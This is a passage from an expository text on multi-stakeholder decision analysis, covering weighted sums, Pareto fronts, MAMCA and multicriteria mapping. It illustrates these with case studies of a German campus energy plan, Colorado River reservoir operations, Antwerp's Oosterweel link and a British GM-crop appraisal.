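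Osika and colleagues, who reviewed the methods for helping people make that final choice, doubt that analysts can easily write down a good combined function in advance. The function often relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that values add up, and the analyst has to redo it whenever someone adds or drops an objective. The reviewers also object that a decision-maker who receives one score per option cannot see how it was produced. An analyst can avoid this problem by printing the components beside the total.

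### Asking for preferences before, during or after the search

The disagreement with defenders of a single score is partly about when to ask people for their preferences. Wolfert and colleagues ask first and then search for the option with the highest combined score, while analysts who compute a front search first and ask afterwards. Interactive methods alternate between searching and asking. The analyst shows a few options, the decision-maker says what to improve and what to give up for it, and the search continues in that direction. Osika and colleagues cite forest management in Finland as an example of interactive search, and the operation of combined heat and power plants as an example of asking afterwards.

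The main reason to ask for preferences late is that people may not have settled ones yet. According to psychological research cited by Osika and colleagues, people often work out what they prefer when they face a choice, and their preferences depend on the context. A resident might give collisions half the weight in an interview, but may well reconsider after seeing that the safest design costs £1 million more than the next safest and prevents one more collision every five years.

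Asking stakeholders for their priorities late also has drawbacks. The analyst may spend weeks of computing time on options that nobody would accept. A group that has seen the options can also adjust its stated priorities to suit its favourite, which is harder when the options are unknown. Interactive search saves computing time, but its result may depend on which options the decision-maker saw first.

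### How analysts compute a front

A computer can find the Pareto front of a short list by comparing every pair of options. This is harder when nobody has listed the options. Thirty yes-or-no features of a street, such as a crossing or a bus stop at a particular spot, allow more than a billion designs, and working out the effects of each may take a slow simulation. Analysts then need a way to find undominated options without examining every design.

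One way to find the Pareto front is to use weighted sums repeatedly. The analyst picks a set of weights, records the option with the highest sum, and repeats with different weights. If all the weights are positive, each winner is undominated, because any option that dominated it would have a higher sum. In the street table, raising group 4's relative weight from 1 to 1.6 and then to 2 finds A, B and C in turn. The weights are used only to search for options, so nobody has to agree that they are right.

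The constraint method optimises one objective and turns the others into limits. Suppose the analyst maximises the total for groups 1 to 3 and sets a minimum for group 4's score. With no minimum, the best option is A, with a total of 26. A minimum of 3 rules out A and makes B the best, with 20. B stays the best until the minimum passes 6, when C replaces it. When options tie, the method may pick one that is dominated. For example, if the analyst maximises group 3's score alone and requires at least 5 for group 4, B and D tie on 6, although B dominates D. The usual remedy is to add a small reward for doing better on the remaining objectives, and Bergup and colleagues built a version of this into their energy model.

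Evolutionary search works on many options at once. In NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm, the computer starts with a random population of designs and simulates each one. It puts the undominated designs in a top layer, the undominated designs among the rest in the next layer, and so on. It keeps designs from the best layers, favouring those that differ most from their neighbours so that the population stays spread along the front. It then combines and alters the designs it kept to make new ones, and repeats the process for hundreds of rounds. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2019), in *An Exploratory Study on Visual Exploration of Model Simulations*, used NSGA-II on a model of wine fermentation. They did not have the code for a wheat model, so they filtered the files of finished simulations instead.

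Search of this kind only approximates the Pareto front, so a design on the computed front may be dominated by one that the computer never tried. Kuraś, Michalski and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Design Thinking Work?*, prove a related result about teams that repeatedly build and test prototypes. If several stakeholders judge the prototypes, then under certain conditions the undominated ones settle into a set that is only locally Pareto-optimal. No small variation dominates any prototype in that set, but a very different prototype might. Their simulations suggest that teams with realistic budgets rarely reach even this set.

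### An undominated option that no weights favour

Repeated weighted sums have a more basic defect, which more computing time does not cure. Suppose group 4 scores design B at 5 instead of 6, and all the other scores stay the same:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 55% A and 45% C | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.65 | 5.15 |

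B is still undominated, since A is worse for group 4 and C is worse for the other three groups. But the last row, a blend of 55% of A's scores and 45% of C's, beats B for every group, so it has a higher weighted sum than B whatever weights the analyst uses. The blend's sum lies between A's and C's, so at least one of those two also beats B. With equal weights on groups 1 to 3, B comes closest to winning when group 4 has about 1.57 times their weight. A and C then tie at 29.1, and B has 27.9.

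On a graph of the scores, B lies in a dent in the front. An analyst who tries every possible set of weights will find A and C but miss B. Yet B is the kind of compromise a council might want, because three groups gain and group 4 keeps the score it has now. The constraint method finds B because, among the options that give group 4 at least 5, B has the highest total for the other three groups.

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the council could draw lots, with a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of C. If the scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, every group should prefer this lottery to B. Osika and colleagues make the general point that an ordinary Pareto set can be wrong if the analyst ignores random choices that are allowed. But the council will still build only one street, and the lottery gives group 4 a 55% chance of ending up with a 2. A council that cares about that outcome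 has a reason to choose B.

The example shows a problem with weighted sums, but not with all ways of combining scores into one. Multiplying the four groups' scores gives 1,296 for A, 1,470 for B and 1,125 for C, which puts B first. A product penalises very low scores more heavily than a sum does, although it requires a scale with a meaningful zero. Some people seem to want this kind of formula even for their own trade-offs. Bergup and colleagues found that most of their stakeholders rejected what an additive formula across criteria implied. They instead used a formula close to a weighted product, which limits how far a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another.

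### Putting the front on a screen

A table is enough for three options. With two objectives and many options, analysts draw a scatter plot, where the front appears as a curve and its steepness shows how much of one objective people give up to gain more of the other. With more objectives, they can draw a scatterplot matrix, a grid with one plot for every pair of objectives. Eight objectives need 28 plots. Each plot shows only two objectives, so an option that looks poor in one may still be undominated because it does well on an objective that plot leaves out.

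A parallel coordinates plot gives each objective or group a vertical axis and draws each option as a line that crosses every axis at its score. In the original street table, A's line is high for groups 1 to 3 and drops to 2 at group 4, while C's line starts low and rises to 9. The lines cross between the last two axes, and readers learn to recognize that crossing as a trade-off. A conflict between groups 1 and 4 is harder to spot if their axes are far apart, so the analyst's ordering of the axes affects what people notice. Osika and colleagues add that these plots become cluttered when there are many solutions.

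Interactive filters help with the clutter. A user who raises the lower limit for group 4 to 5 sees A disappear, and can then relax the limit to see what else it ruled out. Boukhelifa and colleagues gave groups of researchers a scatterplot matrix on a large touchscreen, with colours for different selections and a history of past ones. Participants could also type in a formula to create a new dimension, so they could add a combined score as another axis. The sets they explored had up to eight objectives and between 64 and 13,601 points. The smallest and largest sets both had three objectives, so how much a user has to look through doesn't depend only on the number of objectives.

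Setting a filter also means making some of the judgements that showing the front was meant to postpone. Requiring at least 5 for group 4, for example, is a decision about what that group may lose. The decision is visible and easy to reverse, provided that the decision-maker moves the slider or whoever moves it records the setting for them.

### Why dominance may exclude very little

A front is most useful when it is much shorter than the original list, and this is less likely when there are many objectives. Suppose 100 options have random, unrelated levels of cost and noise. List them from cheapest to dearest. The option in place $k$ is undominated only if it is quieter than all the options above it, which has a probability of $1/k$. Adding $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/100$ gives about 5 undominated options. The same reasoning, extended to more criteria, gives these averages:

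| Number of criteria | Undominated options out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 8 | 82 |
| 12 | 98 |

Real criteria are usually related. If cheap streets also tend to be quiet, the front contains fewer options. If every saving in cost brings more noise, dominance may exclude nothing. The same pattern holds for stakeholder groups, and adding a group can't remove an option from the front unless some options were exactly tied. Purshouse and Fleming drew attention to the problem in 2007, and Özer and Wolfert repeat it among several complaints about Pareto analysis in *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026). Osika and colleagues, who favour the approach, accept that a problem with five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions.

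An option can also be on the Pareto front when only one group likes it. If the council added a street design that group 1 scored 10 and every other group scored 0, the design would be on the front, because group 1 scored no other option as high.

Analysts can shorten a front by clustering similar options and showing one from each cluster, by treating differences smaller than the measurement error as ties, or by applying minimum standards that the decision-maker has approved. These steps make the list manageable, but it then no longer depends on dominance alone. When most options are undominated, shortening the list requires someone's preference, so it matters whether the decision-maker knows whose preference was used.

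Özer and Wolfert also complain that a front leaves people without an answer. Someone still has to choose from it, which takes preferences, so they argue that analysts might as well collect those preferences at the start. They say their method needs no more preference information than a complete procedure for choosing from the front. This is true if the procedure ends with a formula that scores every option, but a council often needs much less. To choose among A, B and C, councillors only have to compare A with B, then the better of the two with C. They don't have to rate streets that nobody has proposed or give each group a weight on each criterion. Leaving the choice open is a reasonable way to save effort when the front has three options, but much less so when it has 300, because most decision-makers will want a formula to help them through the list.

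### Özer and Wolfert's missing optimum

The main and more damaging argument in *Ordering Is Not Deciding* is that filtering by dominance can discard the option with the highest combined preference, even if the analyst later applies the right preferences to the remaining options. Özer and Wolfert built six small problems to test this, and filtering discarded that option in three of them.

One of the three involves a single person and two measures of performance, one of which the person wants as low as possible and the other at a target. Suppose the council can spend from £2 million to £5 million on the street and provide from 0 to 40 parking bays, in any combination. A resident wants low spending and 20 bays, because fewer would leave visitors nowhere to park and more would bring in traffic. The best street for this resident costs £2 million and has 20 bays.

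The analyst has to specify whether more bays are better or worse before drawing a front over cost and bays. If fewer are better, the street with 0 bays at £2 million dominates every other option, and if more are better, the street with 40 bays at £2 million does. Özer and Wolfert also tried the two cases in which higher cost counts as better, to show that the result doesn't depend on the choice of direction. Each of the four fronts is a single corner of the range of possibilities. The resident's favourite is on none of them, so it is eliminated before the analyst asks for the resident's preferences.

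Another of Özer and Wolfert's problems shows how a Pareto front can miss the best compromise between two people. One person always wants more of something, though each addition matters less than the last. The other always wants less, and minds each addition more than the last. Neither has a target level for it, but their combined preference peaks at a middle level. They also share a target for a second measure. Özer and Wolfert found the best compromise in the interior of the possible combinations, so none of the four fronts could include it. They deliberately kept the problems simple and do not estimate how often this happens in practice.

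An analyst can avoid the resident's problem by choosing a better criterion. Measuring the distance from 20 bays, with smaller distances counting as better, leaves the favourite as the only undominated street. When people disagree about the target or the direction, no single criterion will do. But the analyst can draw the front over the stakeholders' own preference scores, as in the street table, and such a front always keeps the option with the highest weighted sum, whatever positive weights anyone later chooses. To see why, let $u_k(x)$ be group $k$'s score for option $x$, and suppose that $x$ has the highest weighted sum but that some option $y$ dominates it. Then

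$$\sum_k W_k\,u_k(y) - \sum_k W_k\,u_k(x) = \sum_k W_k\,[u_k(y) - u_k(x)] > 0$$

because no term on the right is negative and at least one is positive. So $y$ has a higher sum than $x$, which contradicts the assumption. This covers the compromise that went missing, since Özer and Wolfert's combined preference is itself a positively weighted sum of the two people's overall scores.

The guarantee holds only if every group has a positive weight and the analyst uses the same scores for the filter and the sum. If a group has zero weight, a dominated option can tie for first place, although an undominated option will tie with it. If the scores change after filtering, a discarded option may belong back on the front. One more point from group 3 would put D there, and someone who gave most of the weight to group 3 and nearly all the rest to group 4 could then prefer D to every other option. It is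 therefore safer to keep discarded options on file until the scores are final.

The larger drawback is that the analyst first needs each group's overall scores, and so must ask about preferences earlier than defenders of the front had hoped. The analyst could ask for less by scoring each group's satisfaction with each criterion and giving each score its own axis. This also keeps the best option and needs no weights. But four groups with three criteria make 12 axes, and in the random example the filter would keep 98 of 100 options. So Özer and Wolfert are right that analysts need to know what people want from each criterion before they filter, but the proof shows that analysts don't need weights between groups at that stage.

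### Energy plans for a German campus

The campus study by Bergup and colleagues shows how stakeholders can influence which options exist. In a first round of interviews, 16 people described what they wanted from the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum. The team turned their answers into 11 criteria, including investment cost, staffing, exposure to energy prices, land use and truck deliveries to the campus, and used these to guide the search for plans. A second round produced 11 sets of preference weights, which the team used only to rank the plans it had already found.

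The search used a form of the constraint method. The model first found the cheapest plan that met the university's demand without fossil carbon emissions. The team then allowed the cost to rise by 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent and, within each limit, searched for plans that differed as much as possible on the stakeholders' criteria. For example, only pellet boilers and a biowaste plant affect truck deliveries, so the model searched for plans that used these two as much as possible and others that used them as little as possible. For comparison, the team also varied the technologies one at a time, as modellers normally do. The stakeholder-guided search found a wider range of plans on investment cost, staffing, technical difficulty and land needed on campus. On the other criteria, the ordinary search covered nearly the same range.

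Most stakeholders gave economic performance the most weight and the quality of life on campus the least, but they differed widely on how much economic performance, environmental sustainability and security of supply should count. One person with long professional experience declined to weight the environmental criteria because the measures seemed too general.

Eight of the eleven stakeholders ranked the 691 plans in broadly similar ways despite their different weights. Two others, who gave little weight to the environment and more to security of supply, preferred plans that depended less on electricity. High-temperature heat pumps appeared in none of the plans that one of them ranked in the top 10%, and in a tenth of those that the other did. The remaining stakeholder cared a great deal about investment cost and favoured biomethane boilers, which are cheap to build. All eleven ranked the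 cheapest plan between 50th and 200th.

The team had found no plan in everyone's top tenth, but the top plans did share some components. Every plan in every stakeholder's top tenth ran the deep geothermal plant and the recovery of waste heat from the data centre at full capacity. For four other technologies, looking only at the top tenths narrowed the range of possible use by more than 65 per cent. A university could therefore start on the geothermal plant while people still argued about boilers and heat pumps. Someone who saw only 11 favourite plans, or only the plan with the best average, could easily miss this agreement.

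The study also suggests a reason for caution about removing dominated plans. Bergup and colleagues deliberately kept plans that cost up to 30 per cent more than the cheapest, partly because a model never includes everything people care about. Several stakeholders said technical reliability was important, but the team could not model it. A plan that is dominated on the 11 criteria might be the most reliable. Removing dominated plans is safe only if the list of criteria is complete, which is hard to know when some criteria can't be measured.

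### The Colorado River

The campus stakeholders gave interviews but did not explore the plans themselves. The Bureau of Reclamation, the U.S. federal agency that runs the big dams on the Colorado River, let people explore plans themselves. Its rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the river's two largest reservoirs, date from 2007 and expire after 2026. Forty million people depend on the river, and seven states, 30 tribes and Mexico have a stake in it.

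The Bureau of Reclamation, the University of Colorado and the company Virga Labs built a website where anyone could design a strategy for the two reservoirs and run it through the Bureau's simulation model. According to the Bureau's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* page, users could choose among up to 48 combinations of rules for releasing water from Lake Powell and delivering it from Lake Mead. They could test strategies against more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, future demand and starting conditions, and compare hundreds of strategies by their trade-offs and by how well they performed under bad conditions. All strategies were anonymous. A diagram from the Water Resources Research Center (2024) shows that the collection included strategies from stakeholders and hundreds generated by a multi-objective optimisation. Nobody had to withdraw a strategy that another one dominated,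 so users saw more than a strict Pareto front.

Slides from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 6* (2023) list, among the hoped-for benefits of the approach, dialogue about how to balance priorities and about the difference between preferred and acceptable performance. However, RiverWare's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool Training Session* (2023) warned that the modelling left out how shortages would be divided among users. People could use the tool to compare strategies for the river as a whole, but not to see who would lose water under each one. This is like having a front over criteria in the street example, but no column for group 4.

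The website was open from December 2023 to March 2026, and users entered more than 500 strategies. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), the legally required environmental impact statement, explains that these strategies helped shape the alternatives the agency studied, though they did not count as formal input. The upstream and downstream states submitted rival proposals, and the agency concluded that neither side's plan provided a proper basis for running the two reservoirs together. In 2025 all seven states considered an approach based on the available supply, but they never fully accepted it. The agency had planned rules for about 20 years, but without a consensus it proposed a ten-year framework under which it would normally issue new operating rules every two years.

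On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department (2026), the agency's parent department, adopted the framework and the rules for 2027 and 2028, a few weeks after both reservoirs fell to record lows. Nevada sued within days. Heath (2026), in *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*, reported that the state could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet a year, or 71 per cent. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) Casanova (2026), in *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*, reported that Arizona asked the court in October to let it join the case.

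Blaming the website for this outcome would be unfair. The river was shrinking, the states had been in dispute for years, and nobody knows how the talks would have gone without the tool. The 500 strategies may have saved the agency from studying poor alternatives. But the case is a reason not to expect a display of trade-offs to produce agreement when the parties are competing for the same water. Better information about the reservoirs could show the states which strategies would work badly for everyone, but not how to divide a shortage. In the end, the Secretary of the Interior made the decision that the states had been unable to make together.

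## Showing each stakeholder's evaluation separately

Defenders of side-by-side presentation want the decision-maker to see one evaluation per stakeholder group and no overall score, because they treat the pattern of disagreement as a finding in itself. They would point first to the Colorado River website, where users could not see who would lose water under each strategy.

Very different sets of scores can have the same mean. If all four groups score a street design 7, the council can probably build it without much argument. If two groups score it 9 and two score it 5, the mean is again 7 and nobody is worse off than now, but half the groups gain nothing and people will argue about fairness. Design A also has a mean of 7, from scores of 9, 9, 8 and 2. The obvious next step is to ask group 4 what it dislikes about A and whether the engineers could change it, but a councillor who sees only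 the mean has no reason to do so.

Separate evaluations can also show where stakeholders agree. For example, a councillor can see from the table that all four groups prefer B to the present street.

### Seven steps and one chart

Cathy Macharis of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel developed multi-actor multi-criteria analysis (MAMCA) in the early 2000s, mainly for transport projects. It gives each group its own criteria as well as its own weights. Macharis and Januarius (2010), in *The multi-actor, multi-criteria analysis (MAMCA) for the evaluation of “difficult” transport projects*, divide it into seven steps:

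1. The analyst defines the options, which usually include leaving things as they are.
2. The analyst identifies the groups with an interest in the outcome.
3. Each group settles its criteria and gives them weights.
4. The analyst chooses an indicator for each criterion, such as decibels for noise, and a way to measure it.
5. The analyst scores every option on each group's criteria, works out each group's overall evaluation and puts the evaluations together in one chart.
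6. The analyst looks for the criteria behind each group's ranking and tests whether different weights would change it.
7. The decision-maker chooses an option and plans how to carry it out, including ways to soften its disadvantages for some groups.

Multi-actor multi-criteria analysis (MAMCA) starts with the stakeholder groups and gives each group its own criteria, whereas in a conventional analysis everyone weights the same list. The groups' criteria may have little in common, and their results are brought together only at the end. *The Multi-Actor Multi-Criteria Analysis (MAMCA)* (Huang, Lebeau and Macharis, 2020) gives a fictional example about home deliveries in a city. Citizens judge schemes such as cargo bikes and night-time lockers partly on road safety and air quality, while shippers look for cheap deliveries and good service.

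Huang and colleagues also describe software for the method. In its simplest version, each member of a group gives every criterion up to 100 points, and the program divides these by the member's total to get weights. The member then rates each option on a ten-point scale for each criterion. If group $g$ has $h$ members, its evaluation of option $x$ is

$$P_g(x) = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{m=1}^{h}\sum_i w_{mi}\,\frac{p_{mi}(x)}{10}$$

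where $w_{mi}$ is member $m$'s weight on criterion $i$ and $p_{mi}(x)$ is that member's rating. This is the same kind of double sum as in a single-score method, except that it stops at the edge of the group. The average can still hide a minority inside the group, which a later section discusses. The software gives some warning of this with a plot of how far members' weights differ on each criterion.

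In the final chart, the groups are arranged along the horizontal axis, and each option is a line whose height shows its score from each group. Readers can safely compare options within a group, but comparing one option's scores across groups is riskier because a 0.7 from citizens and a 0.7 from shippers are based on different criteria and scales.

In *Multi-Actor Multi-Criteria Analysis* (2023), te Boveldt describes the groups' rankings as a basis for negotiation. If the groups cannot agree on an existing option, they can devise new ones and repeat the analysis. But te Boveldt warns that the method does not resolve conflicts by itself and that the parties must be willing to cooperate.

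### The Oosterweel link in Antwerp

Macharis and Januarius applied the method to the largest infrastructure project ever planned in Flanders, which was meant to close the northern gap in Antwerp's ring road. Planners had wanted to close the gap in the road, the busiest motorway in Belgium, since 1995. The Flemish government's design, known as the BAM route after the public company in charge, ran through a tunnel under the Scheldt and then over the Lange Wapper, a double-deck viaduct through the city. In October 2009 Antwerp held a referendum on whether the city should support a building permit for the route, and almost 60% of voters said no.

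The study compared five options:

- the BAM route, with its bridge
- a 4.3-kilometre drilled tunnel on a different route, which the consultants Arup and SUM Research had proposed
- improvements to the existing Liefkenshoek tunnel
- variable tolls in the existing Kennedy tunnel
- no change

Macharis and Januarius drew up a list of criteria, revised it in interviews with representatives of four groups, and asked them to divide 100 points among the criteria. The two researchers then compared the options in pairs on each criterion, drawing mainly on environmental reports and the consultants' study.

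| Group | Criterion with the most weight | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Construction firms | Profitability (50%) | BAM route |
| Flemish government | Financial feasibility and traffic flow (35% each) | BAM route |
| City of Antwerp | Barrier effect and appearance (27.5%) | The two existing tunnels |
| Port community | Competitive position (40%) | BAM route |

With each group weighted at 25%, the BAM route came first overall, followed by the consultants' tunnel, the Liefkenshoek tunnel, the Kennedy tunnel and no change. In the city's evaluation, however, the BAM route came last, below even no change. It scored best on mobility but badly on nature and on the barrier it would create between neighbourhoods.

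In one test of the group weights, Macharis and Januarius cut the construction firms' weight to 10% and raised the others to 30% each, because earlier agreements left the firms with little negotiating power. The overall order of the options stayed the same.

The city's result was much less secure. Its five options had similar scores, and when Macharis and Januarius swapped the weights on mobility (15%) and barrier effect (27.5%), the BAM route moved from last to first. The city's printed weights also add up to 103 instead of 100. If the error is in the 20.5% for nature, lowering that weight would help the BAM route slightly, because nature was one of its weak points. The error is much smaller than the 12.5-point change in the test, but it could still affect the order because the scores are so close.

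It is also unclear how well the column represents the city. Apart from the referendum, the evidence for it came from interviews with two citizens' action groups, and the list of interviewees includes nobody from the city administration. The government's column rests on one interview, with the minister-president's chief of staff. The count of three groups to one also depends on how the analysts divided the stakeholders. If they had combined the port and the construction firms as business interests, the BAM route would have led for two groups out of three.

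At the end of March 2010 the government kept the route but replaced the bridge with drilled tunnels, on condition that the tunnels met European safety rules, cost no more than the bridge and took no longer to build. Macharis and Januarius see this decision as consistent with their findings, since it kept the benefits for traffic and removed what the city objected to most.

The decision can't be credited to their study, which was not part of the official process. Macharis and Januarius say they can only guess at its influence. They had not scored the tunnel version of the BAM route, because it was not one of their five options. The government also knew about the opposition from the referendum. But a yes-or-no vote could not show which features of the route people would accept, whereas the city's separate evaluation suggested that the bridge was a bigger problem than the route. Someone who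 read only the overall ranking would have concluded that the government should build the bridge.

The tunnels are now under construction, later and at greater cost than planned. Work on the link began in 2018, according to BRF's *Erster Ringpark in Antwerpen eröffnet* (2026). The European Investment Bank (2021), a lender to the project, expected completion by 2030. The contractor FFGB (2026) now gives 2033 for the whole link, with motor traffic using the Scheldt tunnel from 2030. By late 2024 the cost had risen from €6.8 billion to €10.1 billion, which Woof (2024) attributed to more expensive materials and labour, technical problems and extra pollution measures. The project also includes lowering and covering 4 kilometres of the existing ring, according to NEC, whose standard contracts are used for the work on the right bank. This makes it hard to tell whether the tunnels alone would have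 met the government's condition on cost.

The action groups now have a formal role. They and the governments involved are partners in the Toekomstverbond, which was turning to the southern part of the ring by October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Antwerp Ring Day held to discuss road work plans* (2026).

### Mapping views on a genetically modified crop

MAMCA gives each group one score per option, while multicriteria mapping gives each participant a range of scores and records the assumptions behind the lowest and highest. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex and Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch UK tried multicriteria mapping in 1998–9, at the height of the British dispute over genetically modified (GM) food. They published the results in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001).

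*Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) describes a five-step interview that takes about two to three hours. The participant chooses options, defines criteria, scores the options, weights the criteria and reviews the resulting ranking, and can go back to any step to change an answer. All participants judge the same core options so that the analyst can compare their answers, but each can add more options and uses their own criteria.

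Participants give every option two scores on each criterion, one under pessimistic assumptions and one under optimistic assumptions. The interviewer notes the reasons. If $w_i$ is the weight on criterion $i$, the option's overall range runs from

$$L(x) = \sum_i w_i\,s_i^{\min}(x) \quad\text{to}\quad H(x) = \sum_i w_i\,s_i^{\max}(x)$$

where the scores $s_i$ are on a common scale. Suppose a resident gives safety a weight of 0.6 and quiet a weight of 0.4. The resident scores design A between 60 and 80 on safety and between 20 and 70 on quiet, with the low score for quiet applying if the council lets lorries use the street. A's range is then 44 to 76. If the resident scores B between 50 and 60 on both criteria, its range is 50 to 60. The resident prefers A if things go well and B if they go badly, and the notes show that much of the difference depends on lorries. A council could settle that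 with a lorry ban.

The lower end of each of these ranges assumes that every criterion turns out badly at once, which may be very unlikely. Comparing one option's lower end with another's upper end can also be misleading, because the two may assume different things about the same lorries.

Participants can also rule out an option on principle, however well it does on other criteria. Coburn and colleagues defend such judgements against economists who consider them irrational. They compare these judgements to alphabetical order, where a word beginning with A comes before a word beginning with B whatever letters follow.

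For the GM study, Stirling and Mayer interviewed twelve prominent people from government, universities, industry and campaign groups. They asked about six ways of growing oilseed rape: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming and GM crops under three different policies. The participants added 18 more options and defined 117 criteria between them. Every participant, including those from government and industry, had at least one criterion that existing regulation did not cover.

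People differed most in which issues they thought relevant and how they defined and measured them. The weights explained only part of the disagreement, and uncertainty about technical facts was not the main reason for it. Analysts who use a single score and test it by varying the weights could therefore try every possible set of weights on one list of criteria and still never reproduce the view of someone who would have written a different list.

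The map also showed some agreement. Participants with very different views rated organic farming above GM crops on environmental criteria. Organic farming also tended to do best overall, though people disagreed more about this. Only the government's advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops, which were government policy at the time, to statutory ones. Positions were less polarised than the public debate suggested. One participant from the biotechnology industry rated organic farming as highly as any GM option, and one opponent of GM crops accepted that some of them, at their best, might match some alternatives at their worst.

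Stirling and Mayer's study had only twelve participants, chosen to cover a range of positions, so it can't show how common each view was. Its finding that organic farming "tended" to do best describes this panel and might not hold for another. The participants were also all specialists, and they had little chance to discuss their views with each other. Later projects filled some of these gaps. According to the University of Sussex's case-study page, *Multicriteria Mapping*, researchers have since used the method with citizens' panels on the shortage of kidneys for transplant. A 2012 project on climate engineering included both specialists and members of the public. Despite wide disagreement, participants consistently rated cutting emissions above engineering the climate.

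### Stirling's case for plural and conditional advice

Stirling generalized from this work in *Keep it complex* (*Nature*, 2010), arguing that when knowledge is uncertain, experts should give decision-makers advice that is plural and conditional. The advice should set out several reasonable interpretations (plural) and state the assumptions, values or interests that lead to each one (conditional). For example, an adviser might write that option A is best if traffic grows slowly, and option B if it grows quickly or if noise matters more than cost.

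Part of the argument for showing evaluations separately is about accuracy. Stirling reviewed 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported little or no uncertainty, but results from equally respectable studies differed by several orders of magnitude, and their ranges overlapped so much that a government could find support for almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who sees only one of these studies may think that the science has settled the question, but seeing all 63, with their assumptions, would let the minister find out why they differ.

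Stirling also thinks that separate views make political pressure easier to see. In his experience, committees on toxic substances spent hours negotiating a single interpretation even though their members' views remained far apart. Anyone who wants a particular answer then has only one text to influence, and readers can't tell which members compromised. If the committee publishes each view with its reasons, others can compare a position that was changed under pressure with the evidence.

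The last part of the argument is that a single recommendation from experts lets the minister avoid responsibility. The minister can say that the decision was based on science and blame the experts if it goes wrong. If the experts instead say what follows from each set of assumptions, the minister has to pick a set and defend it.

Civil servants told Stirling that results that kept the perspectives separate would be "absolutely no use" for making policy. When he presented the GM study to Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, she immediately saw the value of having the different perspectives laid out. Stirling concludes that the resistance came from the people around the decision-maker. He may be right, but one minister's approval is weak evidence that others would approve, and it doesn't show that any of them would use the results. A later section covers studies of what people do with visible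 disagreement, such as the one on StreetDesignAI.

Stirling also took part in the British government's 2003 science review of GM crops, which openly discussed gaps in knowledge and differences of opinion. He recalls that supporters and critics worked together better than usual because neither side had to win. But the panel's official minutes recorded covert attempts to damage Stirling's career. Publishing disagreement evidently did not stop this pressure, although it did become public.

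Arrow's theorem leaves room for a single score when an analyst can defend a common scale, so it doesn't support as strong a conclusion as Stirling draws. He cites "Nobel-winning work in rational choice", apparently meaning the theorem, as proof that analysis need not lead to a unique answer when people frame a problem differently, and he calls definitive science-based decisions a contradiction in terms.

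The argument about responsibility is strong against a single score from a committee that hides its disagreements behind a consensus, but weaker against a published formula with weights that elected councillors have set. Those councillors have stated a trade-off, and voters can hold them responsible for it. A council that sees separate evaluations could disclose even less by choosing A without ever explaining why group 4's loss was acceptable, so showing evaluations side by side makes deciders answerable only if they also have to give their reasons.

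### Delay, manufactured dissent and weak views

Critics say that plural advice invites delay, because anyone who wants to put off a decision can point to the disagreement and ask for more research. Stirling accepts much of this criticism in a 2019 blog post, *Towards a more convivial politics of science*, writing that closing a debate is how things get done in everyday government and that calls for further research give harmful practices more time to continue.

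He replies that experts can disagree in public without holding up a decision, and that a committee may finish sooner if it does not have to agree on one text. His example is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and reasons and still sets an interest rate. The example is a good one, but the committee has a deadline because it meets on fixed dates, and it combines its members' opinions by majority vote. The separate views explain a choice already made by that vote. A council with no deadline and no rule for combining opinions could look at the street table for years and leave the present street as it is, even though every group prefers B.

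A related worry is that interested parties will manufacture dissent. Stirling himself points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries emphasised spurious uncertainties when the evidence turned against them. If advisers promise to report every perspective, a company can pay someone to put forward one that suits it. In *Keep it complex?*, Golinelli describes a discussion of Stirling's article among researchers at the University of Sheffield, some of whom feared that an attempt to make advice more democratic would give people with something to sell new chances for manipulation.

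Conditional advice offers some protection against manipulation. Stating which assumption would make a product safe, and what evidence supports it, is harder than saying that the science is uncertain. In multicriteria mapping, a lobbyist would have to score each option under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions and explain the scores on the record. This helps only if someone competent reads the explanations and challenges weak ones. A well-funded lobby can produce plausible explanations faster than a small agency can check them. Consensus is also open to manipulation, because a determined minority can block or weaken it.

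Groups can also exaggerate how much they like or dislike a design. If group 4 scored A at 0 instead of 2, A's mean would fall from 7 to 6.5, tying it with B. A side-by-side table has no combined score to distort, and a councillor who notices the 0 can ask group 4 why it rated the design so low. But groups still have an incentive to exaggerate, because a 0 looks more alarming than a 2.

Golinelli's group was most concerned about giving weak views equal space. They discussed vaccines, which the vast majority of scientists consider safe but a few have raised concerns about. An official report presenting both positions side by side might harm public health by leading people to refuse vaccines. Someone also has to decide which opinions to include and help readers judge their credibility.

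Stirling's proposal requires advisers to present reasonable interpretations, not every opinion, so someone has to decide which interpretations are reasonable. Advisers can improve on this by stating how much evidence supports each view and how many specialists hold it, although a reader who skims a chart may miss this and see only two bars of the same length.

The objection is much stronger for disagreements about facts than for conflicts of interest. The evidence against a claim about vaccines may be overwhelming, but the fact that three other groups like design A doesn't make group 4's low score for it any less credible. So an analyst can reasonably keep the groups' interests separate while leaving out discredited forecasts.

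It is easier to separate differences in values from disagreements about facts in MAMCA than in multicriteria mapping. For a rigorous assessment, te Boveldt wants the groups to supply the criteria and weights, and experts and data to supply the performance of each option. In multicriteria mapping, participants judge performance themselves, so their final ranges reflect both their values and their factual beliefs. This was useful for finding out why people disagreed about GM crops, but a decision-maker who looks only at the final ranges can't tell whether people disagree because their values differ or because someone has a fact wrong. The interviewer's notes are therefore essential, and Coburn and colleagues consider them at least as important as the numbers.

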